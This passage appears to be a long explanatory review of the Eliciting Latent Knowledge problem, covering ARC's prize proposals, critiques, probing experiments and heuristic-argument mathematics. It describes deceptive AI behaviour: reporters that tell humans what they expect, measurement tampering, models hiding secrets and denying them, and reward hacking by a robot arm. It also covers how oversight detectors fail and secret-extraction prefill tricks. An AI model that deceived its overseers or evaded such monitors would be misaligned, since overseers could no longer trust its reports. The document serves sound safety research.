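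Other winners proposed limiting how much of the predictor the reporter can read, or compressing the predictor's state until nobody could recover the video from it. The careful thief is again a problem if the reporter chooses what to read. The most efficient way to compress the state might be to simulate a human and discard everything the human would not understand. Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to alter the predictor's state, as if the answer to some question had been different, and then checking whether the consequences made sense. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could treat a small alteration as a signal and make up the consequences that a human would expect.

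Three more prizes went to proposals for training a series of reporters alongside a series of gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough that honesty would be the easiest policy for its reporter, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. They expect a system that becomes honest early in training to stay that way, because staying honest takes smaller changes than becoming dishonest.

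ARC's counterexample uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid. One predictor might track every cell and another might track gliders, with no intermediate method between them. A growing network could add the second way of predicting while still relying mostly on the first. The reporter would then need an entirely new dictionary, and simulating a human might be easier. If so, the reporter would be honest about some of its knowledge but not the rest. This can happen only if the new way of predicting is hard to reach in small steps, and ARC did not show that real training works like that.

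ARC was pleased by the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered. In April 2022, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Mark Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but he thought ARC had not met any core obstruction. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three.

### Whether ELK reaches the central difficulty

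Yudkowsky had described much the same failure years earlier, under the title *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. Christiano and colleagues credit him in their appendix, and say that he was mostly concerned with errors in the training data, while they were mostly concerned with the tie that remains even without errors. Yudkowsky was not hopeful about ARC's approach. His 2022 essay *Death With Dignity* dismisses Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" as having no chance of working in time. *ELK shaving*, a post from May 2022, quotes that line and applies it to ELK, which it treats as a narrow puzzle that lets people feel they are making progress. It also reasonably asks how trusting the reporter differs from trusting the AI not to deceive anyone in the first place.

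In the ELK report, trainers ask the reporter about diamonds and cameras, never about the AI's intentions or whether it is lying. They also train the reporter separately to answer questions, so it need not share the goals of the system that picks the plans. ELK is the problem of making the reporter trustworthy, and these choices make that task more definite but do not solve it.

In July 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI made a more detailed case in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly generalise to many new areas but its alignment does not. He argued that the new abilities may not come from SGD, much as human technology accumulated through culture rather than genes. Exposing bad behaviour to SGD would then do little to correct it. The reporter might also become unable to read the AI's new concepts. He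 compared this to someone scanning mammal brains throughout evolution, decoding vision very well, and then suddenly facing an animal that reasons about topology. If the reporter did keep up with the AI, it would itself have become a powerful mind, and someone would have to ensure its honesty.

Christiano replied at length in the comments. He listed several ways an AI might gain abilities without SGD, such as searching internally for good strategies or finding better ways to think. He thought some of these were real problems but did not see why any would be fatal, since an AI aligned up to that point would also be trying to stay aligned. He asked Soares to describe a particular computation that an AI might be running and explain why the reporter would lose track of it. Without that, he said, the argument was too vague to guide research.

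Another commenter objected that stating the problem faithfully may be the hard part, in which case a researcher who works only on difficulties that somebody can already describe will miss what matters. Christiano said he would take the sharp left turn more seriously if it explained a pattern of failures, but existing proposals were failing earlier, for simpler reasons. He added that people can write down cases in which an AI relies on facts unknown to humans by supposing that some known fact had never been discovered. This is a good defence of working on ELK, but it gives less reason to trust a solution. If a solution survives every case that a few people can think of, that is only weak evidence that it would work on a mind much cleverer than theirs.

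*Two challenges for ELK* makes a different complaint, about the word "knows": it is hard to tell an AI's beliefs apart from its other representations. A network that represents a stolen diamond might believe that the diamond has been stolen, or might only be considering the possibility. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge and did not expect one before the problem was solved. They argued that they did not need one yet, because the network plainly knew the correct answer in all their counterexamples.

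### Whether training would produce such networks

Many machine-learning researchers told ARC that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback and has too little connection to actual risks. Christiano and colleagues shared much of this worry, but they thought their game supplied some of the missing feedback, because a strategy or counterexample that nobody can make precise counts as a failure.

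In the authors' experience, some optimists thought that mismatched concepts would never cause trouble, either because honesty on easy questions would carry over to hard ones or because people would learn to read networks well enough. Others expected trouble only with superintelligent systems, and thought that weaker ones would help solve it first. The authors did not claim to refute either view. The Alignment Research Center conceded in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the failures it described "may or may not come up in practice".

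One contest entrant, who later reviewed the report under its announcement by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), found the worst-case standard strange. Ranking proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster seemed more natural to the reviewer than rejecting one over a single counterexample. The reviewer asked whether ARC would say that some method made the direct translator 2 per cent more likely, and what ARC would do if it came to believe that human-level AI was two years away. The reviewer had also met many people who could not tell whether ELK was supposed to be the whole alignment problem, or where the predictor was supposed to come from.

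The report argues that failed strategies have practical uses. Experimenters can learn from them what to measure, and engineers can try them if honest answers stop generalizing. At least some experimenters took up the problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which presents the work of a group that studies the internals of trained models, says ELK seems to capture "a core difficulty in alignment". An experimenter can study the problem without settling whether the worst case will occur, by taking a network that represents something its trainers got wrong, training a reporter on it, and seeing whether the reporter gives the network's answer or the trainers'.

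## From 2022: experiments on eliciting latent knowledge

ELK is hard to test because an experiment cannot be scored if nobody can check the answers. A physicist who later spent two weeks at ARC wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that the idea made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models. From 2022 several groups tried anyway. They asked networks about things that people already knew, hid some or all of the answers from the method under test, and then used those answers to score it. These experiments drop ELK's central assumption, that humans cannot check the truth, and they vary in how much of the rest of the problem they keep.

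### Searching for truth without labels

Human labels cause much of the trouble in ELK, since a reporter can score well by predicting what the labeller will say. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. As a network processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small formula that turns activations into an answer. Their probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and maps it to a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the text is true.

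They chose the weights by logic alone. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a language model to behave in that way. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and runs both through the network. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. Then it adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

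L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalises uncertainty, and is zero only when at least one of the probabilities is 0. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, and answering 1 and 0 gives a loss of 0. The loss does not determine which of the two groups of answers is the true one. For their scores, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, though they also describe a way to decide without labels.

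"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions, and left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the questions. On average, CCS got 71.2 per cent right. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, got 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on the correct answers got 83.7 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of CCS's four-point gain over asking directly came from one model, T5.

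In the part of the study closest to ELK, Burns and colleagues tried to make the models give false answers by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models did not follow the examples, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8. This is some evidence that a probe can find the right answer when the output is wrong, but it comes from one model that was imitating wrong answers in its prompt. The method kept ELK's ban on using the answers, but any reader could check the questions, such as whether a film review was positive.

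### Whatever stands out most

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the logic in CCS does not identify knowledge specifically. For any yes-or-no feature h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The first term of the loss is then (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also 0 because one of the two outputs is always 0. The probe therefore achieves a perfect loss even if h only records whether the number of letters is even. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that replacing a trained probe's output p with 1 − p on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

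These proofs show that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them. A weighted sum of activations may be unable to express most features of a question. Which feature CCS finds depends on inductive bias, just as it does for the two reporters in the vault example.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by adding one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts containing film reviews. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. With many of the random starting points, its probe sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word. Two standard methods that look for structure in data and ignore logic also picked out the random words.

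Such prompts are unlikely in practice, so they next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt didn't state her opinion on the text in question, but only showed that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give.

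This looks very much like the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues were cautious about that interpretation because, in the version with the stated opinion, the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice in the text.

Burns had argued that a model contains so few truth-like features that people could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, arguing that representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and that each such set of beliefs is as consistent as the truth. For the same reason, they expected that adding more rules of logic to the loss would not help. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most salient difference between the two texts, their wording, and tacitly assumes that knowledge is the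 next most salient.

Farquhar and colleagues' result carries over to the worst case, unlike most of the experimental results here. In ARC's game between builder and breaker, one counterexample defeats a proposal, and they produced one on a real network.

### Models that err on cue

Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But in the situations ELK is about, people can supply correct labels only for easy questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on easy questions stays accurate on hard ones, where the model's own answer is false.

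The researchers needed models that represented the correct answer internally but gave a different one. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and to make a systematic mistake, as humans often do, when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, the model accepts a sum in Bob's case only if its first digit is one too high. Training eight base models on each of twelve sets of questions produced 96 of these "quirky" models.

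A probe trained on Alice's prompts can learn either whether the statement is true or what the model is about to say, because the two match on those prompts. They differ on Bob's prompts, where the experimenters, unlike the trainers of the SmartVault, could see which one the probe had learned.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. To put this on a more meaningful scale, they worked out how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful predictor each probe recovered:

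(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on true answers in Alice's prompts. In the hardest test, probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and scored on Bob's hard ones. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79, which closed about 75 per cent of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best result was 89 per cent of the gap.

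The answer also depended on which layer was probed. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while some on the late layers tracked the model's upcoming output instead. CCS did worse than the best labelled probes. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on easy questions but only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions, even though being able to train on hard questions should be the advantage of a method that needs no labels. Its one attractive property was that it rarely learned to predict the model's output.

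The wording of the questions mattered too. On Mistral 7B, mixing many phrasings cut the average recovery across methods from 63 to 41 per cent and CCS's recovery from 67 per cent to roughly zero, but barely affected the best probe trained on labelled data.

This set-up keeps ELK's assumptions that hard questions have no labels and that there is a gap between what the model represents and what it outputs, but drops the assumption that the model has superhuman knowledge. Mallen and colleagues say they had to drop it because they could not have measured progress in a field where human experts struggle. They had also used Alice to train the truth into the models, in terms that people use.

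### Tampering with the evidence

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, stayed closer to the vault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* and wrote it as a computer program. In each of thousands of short Python scripts, a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber then run their own commands. At the end, three measurements check how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the vault is printed. In one example, the protector rigs the shininess and printing checks, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is safe.

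People can confirm that nobody tampers in a set of simple scripts. For the other scripts, the method gets only the measurements. It must score scripts in which the diamond is really there higher than those in which it only seems to be. Roger and colleagues built three more data sets on the same plan. One contains stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors instead. Another contains programs that may pass their tests without being correct. For example, a function that is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

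One of their detection methods uses disagreement between measurements. When some indicate safety and others don't, somebody has probably tampered with them and only partly succeeded. A probe can learn to recognise those cases, and may then also recognise cases in which the tampering falsified every measurement. Christiano helped devise this method and one other, so here the theorist contributed directly to the experiments.

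Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond scripts. Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of them came close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that they almost matched it, so it is unclear how close they came. On the stories, the best methods beat the baselines but were still far from perfect. On the programs, no method beat the simplest baselines.

This test is the closest to the original problem, because the evidence looks good while the outcome is bad, and the trainers have no labels for such cases. But the experimenters knew where every diamond was, and they or GPT-4 had written the tampering. No AI was trying to get past the detector. The method that looks for half-successful tampering also has to learn from clumsy attempts, which a sufficiently careful thief wouldn't leave.

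### Flagging the odd cases

A less ambitious plan than extracting the truth from a network is to flag cases where it reaches its answer in an unusual way. ARC proposed this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, on theoretical grounds in 2022. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version on their quirky models. They recorded the usual activations on Alice's easy questions and measured how far the activations in each new case were from these. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

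That figure was probably too good, because every normal example contained the name Alice and a detector only had to check whether it was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with sixteen truthful characters and sixteen unreliable ones. They trained the detectors on four of the truthful names and used other names in the test. This made detection harder, or at least no easier, on nearly every set of questions.

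Without access to any test cases, the best detectors averaged about 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. They were often nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on judging whether a review was favourable they averaged around 0.5 on both models, which is no better than guessing. Some of Llama's poor results can be explained by the model not having learned to behave very differently for the two kinds of character. But detectors did poorly on the reviews even where the behaviour clearly differed. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be good enough for low-stakes uses, where people can collect the failures and improve the detector, but that catching a dangerous act the first time would require better detectors and better tests.

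The missing name points to a general problem with these experiments. When researchers build dishonesty into a model, they may also build in a clue that would be absent if the dishonesty arose naturally.

### Models with a secret

By 2025 language models were capable enough to keep a secret in conversation. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained one to give hints about a word without saying it. Their larger follow-up study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), covers three kinds of secret. The first model again hides a word, such as "gold". The second receives a coded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, and follows it without revealing it. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, while denying that it knows the user's gender.

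A second, smaller language model acts as the auditor and tries to guess the secret. The baseline auditor sees only one question and the audited model's reply. Other auditors also get information from inside the audited model, such as the words ranked most likely at a middle layer, or from tricks that use only text. The most effective trick is to begin the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence. Another is to have the model write the user's next message, where its training in secrecy has less effect.

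When the question asked for the secret directly, these two tricks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. The auditor had five guesses at the instruction, and random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The methods that use the network's internals beat the baseline in both settings but worked less well than the tricks. For the hidden word, almost nothing worked at first, but starting the model's reply and asking for the word in another language helped considerably.

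Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results of methods that look inside the network by noting that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case the secret may not show up in the activations. ELK avoids this difficulty because the predictor has to take the theft into account to forecast the video. Cywiński and colleagues also found a flaw in their earlier draft. They had trained two of the models almost entirely on material about the secret, which left traces throughout the activations and made the hidden word unrealistically easy to find. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed much of that advantage.

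These models act on something they deny in words, a part of ELK that the film reviews lacked. But the truth is very easy to check. The researchers chose each secret, it fits in a word or a sentence, and they admit that a person might extract it just by talking to the model for longer.

### Putting activations into words

The activation oracle is the invention that most resembles ELK's reporter. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a language model to answer questions, in ordinary language, about activations taken from the original. The copy's prompt contains a row of placeholders, where the activations are inserted as if they were words. Training used about a million examples and, for a model with eight billion weights, took only the equivalent of ten hours on one high-end chip.

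An auditor can then ask almost anything. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, asks the oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or is in real use. It presents the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

An oracle's answers can be fluent but of little use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that researchers who tried published oracles on safety tasks found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. Another group reduced invented answers by asking several times and keeping only what the oracle said consistently. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether the activations contain a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words. An oracle's failure to report a concept therefore doesn't show that the activations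 lack it.

The two reporters tie here as well. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), 37.5 per cent of the oracle's training data consisted of predicting the text around the activations. An oracle that can reconstruct the text could answer as an intelligent reader of that text would, and be right whenever the reader is. It would also be perfectly consistent, so repeating a question would not expose it. Real oracles may not work like this, but we can't find out by asking them questions that a reader of the text could answer.

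*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model instead of using a separate reader. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, which may help it detect more, but the method gives up ARC's precaution of training the reporter separately.

The best clearly measured results on hidden knowledge from this period come from having the model finish a sentence that the auditor has started. In these experiments, the auditors' employers had planted the secrets.

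### What an average can settle

These experiments don't show whether a reporter would be honest in the worst case. The probes worked because, on these questions, a weighted sum of activations was enough to separate true from false. The ELK report had already set aside such networks as the easy case, and experiments on capital cities or on a diamond in a Python list don't test its counterexamples.

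Averages also don't measure how well a detector performs when a system searches for exceptions. With an AUROC of 0.95, the detector ranks one random pair in twenty in the wrong order. A planner that searches for the best score, like the one in the vault, will tend to find those mistakes. Roger and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and suggest testing the detectors by training an AI to evade them.

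Experimenters may reasonably accept a reporter that is wrong fairly often, though a worst-case theorist would have to reject it. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the people it assists, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose that human reviewers miss one case of tampering in ten, and so does the probe. If their mistakes are independent, only one case in a hundred gets past both. A human simulator would add nothing, because it would fail exactly where people do.

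Real networks may also stay in the easy case. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the truth from the more capable models they tried. Johnston and colleagues found the reverse for anomaly detectors, which did worse on the stronger of their two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The share of the truth that a probe recovers is plausibly the kind of measurable quantity on which Christiano was willing to base a method. But measuring it requires questions with known answers, so anyone who relied on the trend would have to assume that it continues where people can no longer check the answers.

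## 2022 to 2024: heuristic explanations of what a network does

A direct translator and a human simulator may give the same answers, but they compute them differently. After the ELK report, ARC's researchers began to study that difference. If they could state exactly why a network normally predicts a picture of a safe diamond, they might be able to notice, without a trained reporter, when it predicts the same picture for another reason, such as a false screen in front of the camera.

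ARC theorist Neyman (2023) introduced the work in a talk, *Heuristic Arguments*, with the example of a robot arm that OpenAI had tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball, which produced the right image for the wrong reason. By 2024, work on heuristic explanations had largely replaced ARC's earlier approach. Hilton (2024) says in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the ELK report.

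The new plan depends on a precise meaning for "why". Interviewed about the plan by Filan (2023), Mark Xu presented ARC's mathematics as an attempt to supply one. If someone could formalise the rough reasoning mathematicians use when they have no proof, the same formalism might define what it means for a network to reach an output abnormally.

### Why ARC wanted neither a proof nor a story

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability were already explaining trained networks by working out what some of their pieces do and describing those pieces in words. Formal verification offered another kind of explanation, in the form of proofs. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes ARC's research as an attempt to combine the two.

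ARC wanted the explanation to be a mathematical object rather than a description in English. A worst-case method has to work even if a network uses concepts that nobody has a word for, a concern raised in the ELK report. A description in English is also no use to a computer that has to search for explanations and apply them automatically.

A proof is such an object, but ARC thought proof was too strict a standard for large networks. A proof about a network must account for every way its parts could affect each other, including effects unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each effect adds an error term, and the proof must assume the worst about each term, which weakens the final guarantee. A proof that checks every input avoids this problem but requires too much computation for a large network. In earlier work ARC had supported on proofs about a small network, shorter proofs gave looser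 guarantees.

Mathematicians have a similar difficulty when a statement is true because of a lack of structure. Almost everyone expects a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, since nothing seems to favour any digit, but nobody can prove it. A proof would have to rule out every hidden pattern that could make zeros more or less common.

ARC's alternative was to assume there is no structure until someone points it out. Interpretability researchers already do this informally. In one image-recognising network, they found a neuron that detects curves and feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. A proof about the later neuron would have to show that no third neuron detects curves and cancels the signal. The researchers assumed there was no such neuron because nobody had seen one, and their readers accepted that.

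### Counting twin primes

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tried to turn this habit into mathematics. Their starting rule is that if you know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, you should estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and change the estimate if you later notice a relation. They don't claim to have invented the rule, which the mathematician Terence Tao had stated in much the same form in 2012.

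Their first example is estimating how many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, there are below a million. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million, that is 1/13.8. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with a probability of about 1/191, which gives some 5,200 pairs. Small numbers are prime more often than large ones, and using 1/ln x for each x raises the estimate to about 6,200.

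The next step is to look for relations between the two events. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too. A random number is odd only half the time, so this doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. A random number has a two-thirds chance of not being divisible by 3, but if x is a prime above 3, that chance is only one half for x + 2, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. Every larger prime adds a smaller correction of the same kind. Together, the corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, to roughly 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

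An estimate like this can be wrong by chance, or because somebody missed a relation, which is much worse. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the basic rule predicts about one pair, and there happen to be four. For pairs (x, x + 1), the same rule predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility that somebody had missed a relation.

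Christiano and colleagues also give a case where the oversight is hard to spot. They consider whether any positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. By the rule, solutions almost certainly exist but should be rare, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time if the estimate were right. The real explanation is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. With a good deal more work, one can show that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The estimated probability that a solution exists then drops from nearly 1 to 0.

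They regard such a reversal as unusual. Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The rule predicts infinitely many exceptions, very thinly spread (the smallest includes 95,800⁴), and in 1988 a mathematician proved Euler wrong. From a sample of Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, the three estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than 75 per cent of the problems, but they warned against taking the figure too seriously. The figure also doesn't measure how often such arguments are right, which can't be checked while the problems are unsolved.

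### Why not just run the network and count?

Feeding a circuit random inputs and counting the 1s gives an estimate of how often it outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues concede that this is often the more convincing method. If a thousand random inputs all give 1, the true frequency is almost certainly close to 1, and no overlooked relation can invalidate that conclusion.

Sampling is impractical for estimating the probabilities of very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, more than any computer could draw. A short argument about the circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish them immediately.

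Their other objection is harder to make precise. A count gives evidence that something about the circuit makes it output 1, but doesn't identify what. The count would be the same if the circuit were scrambled until nobody could follow it. A short proof does identify the features responsible, and Christiano and colleagues thought a heuristic argument could too, though without the certainty. They therefore wanted estimates that are derived from the structure of a computation and never assume that untried cases resemble tried ones. For example, if you are estimating the sum of a function over a huge number of cases and one value turns out to be 5 higher than you expected, a statistician would raise the estimates for the other cases too, but under their rule you would only add 5 to the sum.

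For most purposes that would waste evidence, but it makes more sense if the network might be deceptively aligned.

A physical example in the paper shows how much a heuristic estimate may miss. Fifteen billiard balls start on the left half of a frictionless table and move off in random directions. Their positions and velocities take 60 numbers to describe, and the probabilities soon become too complicated to write down. If you treat the balls as independent, you only have to follow a distribution over four numbers, which shows that after 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either side. The same method works for 10²⁰ gas molecules. But Christiano and colleagues note that it would give completely wrong answers about a physical system in which complex life arises. Proving the estimate right for a large system would require proving that life is rare in it.

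### The heuristic estimator

A proof verifier is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a supposed proof and checks one against the other. If the proof is invalid, the program has no opinion about the statement. A heuristic estimator is the corresponding program for heuristic arguments. It takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a best guess, written

G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ)

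The estimator takes a set of arguments because no single argument is conclusive. One may be a reason to raise the estimate and another a reason to lower it. The estimator doesn't search for arguments, so its estimate is only as good as the ones people supply.

Nobody had such a program in 2022. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that it should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
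- Estimates are linear: G(aX + bY) = aG(X) + bG(Y), given the same arguments.
- It respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments are present.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

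The fourth and sixth are informal, because nobody had defined "irrelevant" or "relates". The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

A few of them are easy to satisfy. For example, an estimator respects proofs if it accepts only proofs of upper and lower limits and returns the midpoint between the best limits. But its estimates are not linear. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator then returns ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four quantities always add up to 1, so linear estimates would too, but these add up to 2. Presuming independence would give ¼ for each, which gives the correct total.

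One could instead presume independence everywhere. Christiano and colleagues tried this on a small Boolean circuit, a network of gates that combine bits by AND, OR and similar operations. They proposed such circuits as a test bed, which they hoped would be a step towards general arguments, as propositional logic is a step towards the rest of logic. Treating every gate's inputs as independent, they estimated a 47 per cent probability that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 25 per cent, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

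The natural fix is to tell the estimator which correlations to track. Their best attempt did this with cumulants, statistics that ARC returned to in 2025. Probabilities provably lie between 0 and 1, but the estimator often produced values outside that range, so it did not respect proofs. The difficulty is therefore to combine the presumption of independence with respect for proofs. Multiplying is the obvious guess for two quantities when nothing else is known, but there is no equally obvious guess for three quantities together when you know how each pair is related. Christiano and colleagues thought this was the largest obstacle between formal proof and a formal version of heuristic argument.

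Two good arguments can be hard to combine. Take a set of points joined by weighted arrows, and consider all the round trips that visit every point once, where the weight of a trip is the product of the weights on its arrows. You can estimate the total weight of these trips from the average weight of the arrows leaving each point, or from the average weight of the arrows arriving, and the two answers may differ widely. Presuming independence once more gives a way to merge them, and for many kinds of graph the merged estimate is better than either. But where a few arrows have most of the weight, it can be worse than the crude estimate that uses neither argument. The method imagines drawing arrows at random, so it may draw a heavy arrow twice, and the trip then leaves one point twice and arrives at another twice. Correcting for this usually improved the estimate a good deal. ARC's researchers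 expected every failure of this type to have some such explanation, which is a large assumption, and ARC spent much of the following years on it.

They deliberately left one attractive property off the list: that more arguments always improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and you know nothing else about them, so you estimate their sum as 0. Someone proves that A is +1, and your estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made your estimate worse. With a hundred such terms, someone who wanted to mislead you could make your estimate badly wrong using only valid arguments, by proving the value of every +1 and leaving out the rest.

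Because of this, they asked for an estimator that accepts good arguments and also withstands misleading ones. For a well-established estimate, such as the number of twin primes, there should be some way to write the argument so that the estimate stays close to the established value even if an opponent adds any number of misleading arguments. This applies Christiano's worst-case standard to arguments instead of training methods. An estimator could pass a test on the known examples by having their answers built in, so they planned to keep a private set of examples for testing.

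### Surprise accounting

An estimator needs explanations to work with, and a computer that searches for them needs some way to tell a good one from a bad one. ARC's 2024 post on formal verification proposes to measure this in bits. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads is a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row 10 bits. The score of an explanation is

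total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts the coincidences the explanation relies on. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. An explanation with a lower total is better.

The post's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 input combinations. If each output were a coin toss, 256 TRUEs would be a surprise of 256 bits.

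Noticing that the last gate is an OR counts as 1 bit of surprise, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so the surprise is now only log₂(1/0.75) bits per case, or about 106.25 bits for all 256.

The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, and in all later layers either both have one or neither does. This holds for 15 pairs, so noticing it adds 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, and if they disagree, at least one of them is TRUE. But the tendency halves with each layer, because the explanation does not yet include any pattern in the ANDs and ORs, and the correlation between the two inputs to the last gate is only −0.125. The chance of TRUE therefore rises only from 0.75 to 0.78125.

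Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The seven such pairs add 7 bits. Together with the earlier observations, this means the bottom half computes the exact opposite of the top half, so the OR of the two halves is always TRUE.

| What somebody has noticed | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise left over (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
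| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

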